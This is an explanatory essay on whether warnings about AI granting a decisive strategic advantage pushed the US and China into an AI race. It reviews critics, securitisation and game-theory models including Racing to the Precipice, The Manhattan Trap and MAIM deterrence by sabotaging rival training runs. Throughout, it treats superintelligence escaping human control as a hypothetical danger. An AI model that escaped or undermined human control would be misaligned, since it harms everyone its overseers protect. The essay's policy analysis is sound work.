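# Did warnings about decisive AI power push governments into a race?

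## The claim and how it can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. For well over a decade, some researchers, writers and funders have warned that such systems could cause a catastrophe, either by escaping human control or by giving overwhelming power to whoever controls them. These *risk thinkers* disagree about policy, sometimes bitterly. But many of them have taken seriously the argument, which is of obvious interest to governments, that the first state to build very powerful AI might gain a lead no other state could ever close.

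The American government did come to treat AI as a race. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list some of the signs in *Against racing to AGI*. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. Several critics say the thinkers who warned about AI risk helped to cause this race. According to these critics, officials heard that whoever built the technology first could dominate the world, and concluded that they should build it first.

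### How a small lead could become a large one

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument its standard form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The United States has had the world's largest economy and strongest armed forces for decades without meeting that standard.

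Technological leads usually shrink. Rivals buy the product, hire the engineers, steal the plans or work out the technology themselves. AI might be an exception because AI research is itself intellectual work, which a capable enough AI could do. Better AI would then speed up the research that produces better AI, and the loop could run faster and faster. This is usually called an *intelligence explosion*.

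It would matter who was ahead when the loop started, because the faster capability grows, the larger the gap that a given time lag produces. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one six months behind the other, and suppose (crudely) that a single number measures how capable their systems are. With a lag *L* and a doubling time *D*, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). If capability doubles every two years, a six-month lag gives 2^(6/24), or about 1.19, which is a lead of 19 per cent. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same lag gives 2^6, or 64, even though the follower has not slowed down.

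That sum leaves out theft and imitation, and it doesn't explain why capability would turn into power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct how supporters of racing think this would happen: AGI automates most labour, large numbers of AI systems speed up economic and technological progress, and economic and technological superiority becomes military superiority. The last step is the hardest to judge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear that AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that even a superintelligence would struggle against the available countermeasures, and other writers who expect spies to make any lead brief. The feedback loop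 is less speculative than it was in 2014, since AI coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering, but whether a lead would last long enough to matter remains open.

### Three beliefs that people run together

People who say that America must win the AI race usually believe three things: that AI will be very powerful, that the first to build it will gain lasting dominance, and that China is trying to get there first. Someone can hold one of these beliefs and reject the others.

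A writer quoted by the Lowy Institute accepts that AI will be powerful but rejects the idea that it will give one country a decisive advantage. The writer argues that Chinese laboratories are close enough behind to follow the Americans to superintelligence, and that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. On this view, countries have a future to compete over but no finish line to reach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that countries compete over economic output, yet "there is no GDP race", because no level of output ends the contest. A state that expects AI to be merely very valuable has good reason to invest in it but can live with coming second, unlike a state that expects the winner to dominate everyone else.

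The distinction between useful AI and decisive AI matters for assigning responsibility. Generals and technology companies could see without philosophers' help that AI would be useful. The idea that an AI race could reach a point after which the loser can never recover is much more distinctive to the risk thinkers.

Whether China is racing to build AGI is a separate factual question, and people who follow Chinese policy closely dispute it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of the influential policy advisers in Beijing did not think AGI was imminent, and that China's leaders had not made it a national target but had focused on spreading existing AI through the economy. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the disagreement as a dialogue. The believer in a Chinese race points out that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership,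 explicitly stressed the development of AGI in spring 2023. The sceptic replies that an earlier, much-advertised "AI megaproject" came to only $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects.

### Three versions of the accusation

In January 2025, Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics at the consultancy Bismarck Analysis, published *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), a criticism of the organisations then lobbying Washington about AI risk. If they convince the American government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, he writes, the government will not regulate AI to a halt but "will drive research and development for military purposes". He expects the same researchers to do much the same work for military laboratories.

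Landau-Taylor bases his claim partly on his reading of how the United States has treated powerful new technologies over the past hundred years, and partly on how AI companies were founded. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event of the Singularity Institute, which the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at an AI safety conference and helped found OpenAI months later. In Landau-Taylor's telling, people who wanted to slow AI down persuaded entrepreneurs that AI was possible and supremely important, and the entrepreneurs then built it. He says he expected this, and that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement whether their awareness campaign might speed up the research they feared. By his account, both already knew the "arms race" objection, but neither had an answer.

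The company story is good evidence that a warning can lead people to do what it warns against, but it is weaker evidence about states. An entrepreneur who hears that AI will be enormously powerful can found a company the next month, and doesn't need a foreign rival as a reason. Landau-Taylor concedes something close to this when he notes that the people making the arms-race objection in 2013 had imagined competition with foreign projects on the scale of the Space Race, whereas American firms ended up competing for profit. His claim about government was still a forecast when he made it, and it depends only on the belief that AI will be very powerful. He sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, and his argument works just as well if it never comes.

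In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, traces American chip restrictions on China to two sources. One was *compute governance*, a proposal popular among AI safety researchers to control AI by controlling the advanced chips that train and run it. The other was a fashion in Washington for "choke point technologies", which a rival needs and cannot easily make. On his account, a general worry about the misuse of AI narrowed into a worry about China around 2021 and 2022. Officials came to believe that the country whose company reached AGI first would hold a decisive strategic advantage, and the result "now appears to be a self-fulfilling prophecy". He thinks a government that believed its rival was close to AGI might attack data centres, and that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made.

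Triolo quotes no official stating the belief he attributes to officials. He relies mainly on careers and grants. For example, former staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown think tank that received money from the risk-minded funder Open Philanthropy, went on to the White House and the Commerce Department. Triolo also defends Bostrom, saying that Bostrom raised decisive advantage when discussing open and closed AI development, not great-power competition. That may be fair to the paper on openness he cites, but it is less fair to *Superintelligence*, where rivalry between states was already part of the argument. Rendall and colleagues cite the book both for the possibility that a state could take over the world by building superintelligence first and for the danger of preventive war.

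Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on the risks of frontier AI, instead blames those who promote the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance. His chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction", in a 2026 Springer volume, concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), by one of his co-authors, explains that he calls the fiction dangerous because it distorts reality and could also become self-fulfilling. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces at length a statement of the same position, which adds that many of the story's prominent promoters stand to gain from it through investments and lighter regulation. On this view, the race to AGI that does exist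 is between companies headquartered mostly in the United States.

The three critics share a worry about the consequences but disagree about who or what is to blame. Landau-Taylor blames the risk thinkers themselves. Triolo blames the combination of their ideas with an existing security doctrine. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI risk himself, mostly blames people with something to sell. A reader could accept his whole account and still think that most of the people Landau-Taylor blames are not at fault.

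### The first reply

The obvious defence is that most risk thinkers argued against racing. Plenty of their published work supports this, although those papers are not a survey of their views. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the dangers of both race rhetoric and a real race, including cut corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further, arguing from the racers' own premise that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, a race to build it is extremely dangerous for everyone in it, including the United States.

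There were prominent exceptions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that America should compete fiercely, partly because a healthy lead would leave time to make the technology safe. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By late 2024, as Triolo points out, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI and block its adversaries' access to chips. Landau-Taylor also acknowledges that the movement is split between supporters of strict export controls and supporters of conciliation and a treaty.

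Advice against racing defends the intentions behind a warning, but the critics' charge is about its effects. A warning of this kind combines a factual claim, that the technology could give one state control over the rest, with a recommendation that states restrain it together. An official can believe the claim and reject the recommendation. This may come naturally to a national security official, whose job is to make sure that no rival ever gets such control.

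The other half of the defence, that governments would have noticed AI even if nobody had read Bostrom, is stronger. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Defence contractors and think tanks responded at once. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

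It does not quite refute the accusation, because governments could notice AI without believing that whoever got there first would win for good. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in American policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. These do sound like the risk thinkers' ideas. Even before that, Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, worked at the National Security Commission on AI, whose 2021 report called for much more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Transformer has a stake in this question, which it discloses, because its main funder is Open Philanthropy (now under a new name), one of the organisations whose influence the article describes.

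### Beliefs that make themselves true

Triolo and Ó hÉigeartaigh both use the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", which the American sociologist Robert K. Merton made famous in a 1948 essay. His best-known example is a sound bank rumoured to be about to fail. Depositors hurry to withdraw their money, and because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash, the bank fails. The rumour was false at first, but the depositors made it true by acting on it. Merton's definition starts from a false belief, but people can also make a belief come true by acting on it while its truth is still unsettled.

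The belief that China is racing fits this pattern well. Suppose China is not racing, but American officials think it is, so they speed up their own programme and cut off China's chips. Chinese leaders may then reasonably decide that they cannot risk being left behind. Rendall and colleagues fear this sequence. A collection of Cambridge essays, which Computer Weekly covered in June 2026 in *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, likewise argues that the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

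The belief that AI will be very powerful is also partly self-fulfilling, because it attracts money and money buys progress. But the belief that a lead in AI will bring lasting dominance mostly isn't. If nuclear submarines stay hidden and spies keep stealing designs, a lead in AI won't bring control of the world, however firmly Washington believes it will. Acting on that belief could still produce a race, and the winner could gain much less than expected.

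Merton also saw why such cases are hard to prove. Once the bank has failed, whoever spread the rumour can cite the failure as proof that they were right. Similarly, a Chinese push for AGI in the late 2020s would look like confirmation both to people who predicted it in 2022 and to people who think the prediction provoked it. Only the order of events can separate these explanations, so a test has to compare what China was doing before the American policy with what changed afterwards. A more modest accusation doesn't depend on China's reaction. Landau-Taylor would still be right if the warning led the United States to speed up while China carried on as before, although the prophecy would not have fulfilled itself.

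*Securitisation*, a concept from international relations, describes an earlier stage, in which an idea becomes a reason for state action. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others developed the concept in the 1990s. Somebody presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as a nation. The issue is securitised only if the relevant audience accepts this, and measures that ordinary politics would have blocked then become possible.

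In 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was an attempt at securitisation that named the technology as the threat. In race framing, where AI is a contest that one state will win, the threat is a rival state that has the technology. The two framings call for nearly opposite policies, since a government that fears the technology will naturally try to restrain everyone who might build it, while one that fears a rival will try to build it sooner. Critics claim that risk thinkers raised the alarm about the technology and officials applied it to rival states.

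Officials may equally have raised the alarm themselves, for reasons that don't depend on superintelligence. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews the academic and policy literature and finds that securitisation largely drives talk of an AI cold war. It attributes this securitisation to state actors and policy pundits, who see AI with both civilian and military uses as key to national security and ideological competition.

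### Five tests of influence

Accusations of influence are easy to make and hard to refute, because almost everyone in AI policy has met, funded or read almost everyone else. Five tests make it possible to compare government decisions.

| Test | What counts for influence | What counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Someone who held the belief advised the people who decided, worked for them, or wrote something they read. | Those who held the belief had no route to the people who decided. |
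| Timing | Policy changed after officials met the idea, and soon enough to connect the two. | Officials had settled the policy before they met the idea. |
| Wording | Officials used ideas specific to the warning, such as a lead nobody can reverse or AI that improves AI. | Officials wrote only of leadership and competitiveness, as they had about earlier technologies. |
| Stated motive | The people who decided gave lasting dominance through AI as their reason. | They gave other reasons, such as conventional weapons, trade or jobs. |
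| Other causes | Older rivalry, lobbying and the progress of AI would not have led to the same decision at the same time. | Those causes would have been enough without the warning. |

Access is the easiest of these to show but the weakest evidence, since officials listen to many people and ignore most of them. Wording is stronger evidence, but the word "race" alone does not show that officials accepted the warnings. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI under Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", while the administration he served made winning the race its slogan. For David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, winning meant that the world would run on American technology, which is a goal a company could have for any product.

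Stated motives also need care, because an official who wants a chip factory or a weaker regulation has a reason to mention China whether or not China is the motive. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer about what she called an open secret in Washington: "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." What officials wrote or said privately at the time deserves the most weight, followed by speeches and then memoirs.

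The hardest test is whether other causes would have produced the decision anyway, and a decision can pass all the other tests and fail this one. The answer can also be partial. For example, rivalry with China might have been enough to produce some restriction on chips, while the belief in a decisive advantage determined how severe the restriction was or how early it came. The warning would then have shaped the policy without being necessary for it.

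The same standard must also apply to decisions that restrained AI. If a risk thinker's job in the White House is not enough to show that the warnings caused a race, a similar job in London is not enough to show that the warnings caused a safety institute.

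## How belief in a decisive advantage leads to racing or to restraint

A government that thinks the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others has good reason to build it first, but also good reason to make sure that nobody builds it. Its choice depends mainly on how dangerous it thinks the technology is and what it thinks its rival intends. A small example from game theory shows exactly how.

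### A worked example

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two states each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to restrain their AI programmes or to race. If both restrain, each gets 10, representing the ordinary benefits of AI in a fairly stable world. If only one races, it gets V − L, where V is the prize it believes a decisive advantage would bring and L is the loss it expects from AI that escapes control. Its rival gets −L, because it wins no prize and an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm it too. If both race, each has an even chance of the prize, but hurrying raises the expected loss from L to M, so each gets V/2 − M.

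| Case | V | L | M | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modest prize | 8 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 | −4 | −2 | Copy the rival |
| Large prize | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 | −4 | 4 | Race |
| Large prize, great danger | 20 | 12 | 14 | 10 | 8 | −12 | −4 | Copy the rival |

With the modest prize, a state whose rival restrains gets 10 from restraint and 4 from racing. If the rival races, the state gets −4 from restraint and −2 from racing. Each state therefore does best by doing whatever the other does, a situation that game theorists call a *trust dilemma* or stag hunt. Two states with these interests will both race if they expect each other to race, and both hold back if they expect restraint. Either belief is self-fulfilling in the strict sense, because the belief alone determines whether it comes true.

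If the prize rises to 20 and the danger stays the same, racing brings 16 instead of 10 against a rival that restrains, and 4 instead of −4 against a rival that races. Each state races whatever it expects the other to do, and both finish with 4 when they could have had 10. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. A state that expects its rival to race is now correct, but the rival would race even if nobody expected it to. The race is caused by what the states believe about the prize, and that belief doesn't have to be true. If both think V is 20 when it is really 0, they still race, and each ends up with −6.

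Raising the danger as well, with L at 12 and M at 14, brings back the trust dilemma. Racing while the rival holds back is then worth only 8, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back would rather do the same.

The risk thinkers' warning contained both the prize and the danger. A government that hears only about the prize moves from the first row of the table to the second, where racing is the best choice. A government that hears all of it lands in the third row, where restraint is possible but only with trust or some way of checking on the rival. It is easy to work out how much trust. If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is the better choice when

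p(10 − V + L) > (1 − p)(V/2 + L − M).

The left side is what a state loses by racing when its rival restrains, and the right side is what it loses by restraining when its rival races, each weighted by its probability. With the modest prize, the condition is 6p > 2(1 − p), so a state must be more than 25 per cent confident that its rival will restrain. With the large prize and the great danger, the condition is 2p > 8(1 − p), so it must be more than 80 per cent confident. A government that believes the warnings about both the prize and the danger can still choose restraint, but it needs far more trust in its rival than it did before the warnings.

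These percentages depend entirely on the numbers chosen. The example also understates the harm of losing, because it counts the danger the loser shares with the winner but not the harm of being dominated. Suppose domination adds a further harm of 8, and a two-sided race gives each state an even chance of suffering it. The trust needed in the modest case then rises from 25 to 50 per cent. Supporters of racing would say that this is the harm they care about most, and it does make restraint harder.

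The model is also simplified in that the two states are identical, they choose only once, and there are no private companies. Real governments can watch each other and respond, which helps restraint if they detect cheating in time, but an intelligence explosion might leave them no time. Real rivals are also unequal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) builds a similar two-state model that includes the size of the lead, on the grounds that the leading state may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the state behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

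### What the danger has to do to deter anyone

Some formal models predict a race however dangerous AI is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that slows down to work on safety loses ground if the other carries on, so both settle for less safety than would be best for the world. The paper justifies this by saying that strategic defeat is an immediate risk and misaligned AI a prospective one. But the security formula leaves out the danger from misaligned AI, so a greater danger wouldn't change the states' choices. The model describes quite well a government that has heard that AI could bring a decisive advantage but not that it is dangerous, but it can't predict what a government that had heard both would do.

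*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more troubling, because the states it models know about the danger and race anyway. If one side's AI destroys everyone, a state that waited is destroyed too, so waiting gives no protection. The paper therefore finds a "suicide region" in which rational players deploy early even though they expect to lose by it, and this region grows as the danger increases.

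The worked example partly supports this. If the rival is certain to race, a state compares V/2 − M, its payoff from racing, with −L, its payoff from holding back. The only danger that affects its choice is therefore M − L, the danger its own racing adds. If that is zero, even a tiny prize is enough to make racing the better choice. The danger can discourage racing only if the rival might also hold back, or if a second racer makes things noticeably worse than one reckless competitor would.

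There are decent reasons to think racing undermines safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as much time to study each generation of AI systems before a more capable one replaces it. They also note that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when the result is bad.

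### Racing to the precipice

People at Bostrom's institute in Oxford had modelled this problem before *Superintelligence* came out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. The model draws each team's skill at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety builds its AI first. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

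A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, but it considers a rival's safe and successful AI as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, the safety level times the enmity. But the team would win one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut makes disaster more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives a safety level of µ/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, rising to 80 per cent with five teams.

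Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everybody's. With two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, enmity 1 | µ = 1, enmity 0.5 | µ = 2, enmity 1 | µ = 2, enmity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own skill | 67% | 56% | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 42% | 42% | 23% |

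Less enmity between teams reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged. So does a larger µ, because recklessness then gives less of an advantage relative to skill. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know no one's skill, not even their own, because a team that knows a rival is close behind also knows that cutting a few precautions could decide the race. Knowing everyone's skill is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, but the reverse is true when enmity is low and µ is small.

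The accusation against the risk thinkers can be expressed in the model through enmity, *e*. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to mean permanent subjugation has an enmity close to 1, even if it has no particular hatred for anybody. If warnings convince officials that the winner will dominate for good, they raise *e*, and in the model a higher *e* means fewer precautions. The paper leaves out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think something like this could happen. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

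*Racing to the Precipice* examines how dangerous a race becomes, but not whether one starts. In its model, no team can stay out or sign an agreement. All the teams feel the same enmity, and they settle immediately on their final safety levels instead of reacting to one another over time, which the paper admits is a simplification. Its result about information can also mislead. In the model, knowing how close a rival is to finishing raises the danger. In a trust dilemma, states need to know whether the rival is racing at all, and that information can stop a race. An inspection might well reveal both kinds of information.

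### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman ask what else must be true if supporters of racing are right that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, that states care above all about survival, and that states understand what is at stake. For the first builder to gain that advantage, its AI would have to become much more capable very quickly, because slower progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. The AI would also have to be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent.

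A rival that understood this would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to avoid this risk. China might not have noticed what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing America. America might keep its project secret, which is hardly realistic for something so large. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but in a race that close America would not be far enough ahead to slow down for safety. Chinese spying would not help either, because the project would arm China if spies could steal the results and give China more reason to attack if they couldn't.

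If America got through all this and finished first, it would own a system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces, presumably including its own if the system escaped control. A leap in AI fast enough to give America a decisive advantage would also leave little time to work out how to control the system. Even a system that obeyed orders would give whoever held it, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, the same advantage over other Americans that America had over China. Katzke and Futerman doubt that liberal democracy could survive that.

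They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma that people have mistaken for a prisoner's dilemma. In their table, which their text says to read with the column player's payoff first, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state needs to be only about 11 per cent confident that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice.

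The first half of the argument is strong, because it is difficult to believe both that superintelligence would give one country control of the world and that every other country would do nothing about it. The second half is weaker. Katzke and Futerman say that the further apart mutual restraint and mutual racing are in value, the less confidence a state needs, so that verification "could be far from perfect". This is true if the other two payoffs stay the same, but in the worked example they change. When the prize goes from modest to large and dangerous, the gap in value between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens from 12 to 14, yet the confidence needed rises from 25 to 80 per cent. A bigger prize makes cheating more tempting and leaves a state worse off if it holds back alone. The extra danger can't fully offset this, because a state faces most of it whether it races or not.

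Another example in the same paper shows more clearly how hard restraint could be. In it, American officials think there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence. They also think that if America doesn't build one, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which would mean either Chinese dominance or a loss of control. If they count these outcomes as equally bad, they will build it, but they would hold back if they put the chance of China building one at 5 per cent. Their decision therefore depends on an estimate of Chinese intentions, for which they may have very little evidence.

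Katzke and Futerman hope that inspections could supply the evidence. They take the main obstacle from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can reveal enough to endanger the inspected state. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an easier case, since building it would take enormous data centres that satellites can see and that can be kept separate from the rest of the economy. They concede in a footnote that training spread over many sites, or much more efficient algorithms, would weaken this argument. A more immediate problem is that the leading companies build their most capable systems as commercial products, so inspectors would have to distinguish next year's product from a forbidden weapon.

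### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to wreck any attempt, which doesn't require them to trust each other. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google who chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

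A state would first use espionage to find out what its rival was building. It could then use insiders or hackers to tamper covertly with the training, so that the finished system performed poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers, their cooling or their power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centre. Defending against these attacks would be very difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the attacking state could sabotage it during construction.

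They think states are already in this position, and they use it to criticise the alternatives. They argue that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, built in the desert with a staff that would have to include many Chinese nationals, would be visible from space and would invite attack. They think a moratorium would fail because military planners want the capabilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger the pause, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

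The threat of sabotage can make restraint the better choice in the worked example, even without a treaty. With the large prize and little danger, racing alone is worth 16 and mutual restraint 10. If a sabotaged project is worth nothing, a lone racer that expects sabotage with probability *q* gets 16(1 − q) on average. When *q* is above 3/8, the state does better by holding back, as long as its rival does too. The risk of losing the prize to sabotage is enough to change its choice, even if it trusts its rival no more than before and is no more worried about losing control.

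Deterrence by sabotage requires that the sabotage be effective and that the rival expect it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt both. Governments would guard such projects far better than companies do now, and AI systems could find and repair weaknesses in the defences. Even in wartime, states with strong cyber forces have rarely used them to do severe, targeted damage. If hacking and insiders stopped being enough, only missiles would be left, and a state might fire one at the wrong data centre because its rival had started hiding its work. Meanwhile, algorithms and chips would keep improving, and a determined state might eventually no longer need a large data centre. They think deterrence might therefore provide some time, which could be valuable, but they don't expect it to hold permanently.

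Rendall and colleagues question whether governments would be willing to attack a rival over its AI program. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until somebody builds it. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues don't rule out an attack, since Washington risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, but by then a threat might come too late to deter anybody.

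Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe that advanced AI is either extremely dangerous or decisive, and that their rivals believe this too. Anyone hoping to use MAIM to calm governments would therefore have to persuade them of both points first, and doing so might start a race before it produced a stalemate.

### Doubting the prize

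Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the payoffs as a supporter of racing might see them. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state and a mutual race 2, while if only one state races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 to account for its catastrophic risks, but racing is still the best choice. Next they lower the lone racer's payoff to 3, because the winner may not come to dominate anyone. Now a state that is sure of its rival's restraint gains nothing by racing. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 to include the benefits of cooperation, and the game becomes a trust dilemma.

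They warn that only the order of the numbers should be taken seriously. In their version, the danger alone never gets the states out of the prisoner's dilemma, because they subtract it only when both race. The states escape by doubting that racing would bring a decisive advantage and by expecting benefits from cooperation. Katzke and Futerman assume the advantage is real and base their case for restraint on the danger. *The Manhattan Trap* should therefore be more relevant to readers who think a decisive advantage is likely, since doubting it already weakens the reason to race.

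Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever anyone else does, because they think no such certainty exists. A state that races gives its rival evidence that restraint is hopeless, and so may cause the rival to race too. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats China's choice as fixed, but it doesn't help an official who thinks China will probably race and has to decide this year what to do.

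Mateusz, writing for Convergence Analysis, the research group where Katzke also worked, breaks the case for racing into four claims. The first is that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage. The second is that it would be good for the United States to have one. The third is that the United States could get one soon enough to make the attempt worthwhile. The fourth is that trying would be America's best course even after other countries had reacted.

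Mateusz is most sceptical about the third. America was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. China is far closer to America in strength than any of them were. If both countries race for a decisive advantage that neither can reach, the likely result is a long stand-off between two heavily armed powers, with AI built into their nuclear forces. A government may also win the race and gain only a stronger position in negotiations, which is close to the case in the worked example where V turns out to be 0.

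Rendall and colleagues bring most of these arguments together in their October 2026 paper. The "triple risk" of the title is that a country that races may lose the race, start a war, or lose control of what it builds. Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy lead would allow time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that the lead would have to survive a possible Chinese attack and that the American government would have to want to use it for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would.

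Their most practical suggestion is that countries give their rivals whatever they learn about making AI safe, which requires no agreement. Each country has a reason to do this because none wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

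In the worked example, a safety breakthrough that cut L and M from 12 and 14 to 4 and 6 would make the dangerous prize attractive and racing the best choice for both sides. Each would end up with 4, which is better than the −4 from a dangerous race. But if they had already agreed to restrain themselves, the breakthrough could tempt them to abandon an arrangement worth 10.

### Why partial awareness may be the most dangerous

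In 2025 Futerman, co-author of *The Manhattan Trap*, took a more worried view of what happens as a government wakes up to AGI. By "awake" he means that a government knows superintelligence is possible, gives it high priority, appreciates the idea of a decisive advantage, and sees something about it as a threat to survival. He admits that this lumps too much together. He argues that the best policies need a very awake government, but that a fairly awake one may be more dangerous than one that has hardly noticed AGI. He calls this middle stretch the "valley of doom".

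A government with little awareness of how powerful AI could become treats it as an ordinary political issue. Voters worry about jobs, fraud or what chatbots do to children, and politicians may respond with rules that happen to slow AI companies down. Officials who fear extinction may also get modest measures passed. As the government comes to understand that superintelligence could be decisive, it starts to see China as the threat, and national security tends to override the ordinary worries. It has a security reason to stop racing only if it also sees that the race itself endangers it.

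The three rows of the worked example follow the same path, from a modest prize to a large one to a large one with great danger, but they suggest one correction. On the far side of the valley, where a government sees both the large prize and the great danger, it still faces a trust dilemma, and it needs high confidence in Chinese restraint before it will hold back. A fully informed government that put the chance of Chinese restraint at 60 per cent would race, while a less informed government with the same estimate would not.

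Futerman is making a political judgement here, and he does not use history to test where the valley begins. In 2025 he did not think Washington had reached the bottom of it. He thought most officials were worried about a general technology race and had not come to see superintelligence as a struggle for national survival. In December 2024 he and Katzke had similarly judged that the idea of racing to superintelligence had not yet much influenced American military and industrial policy.

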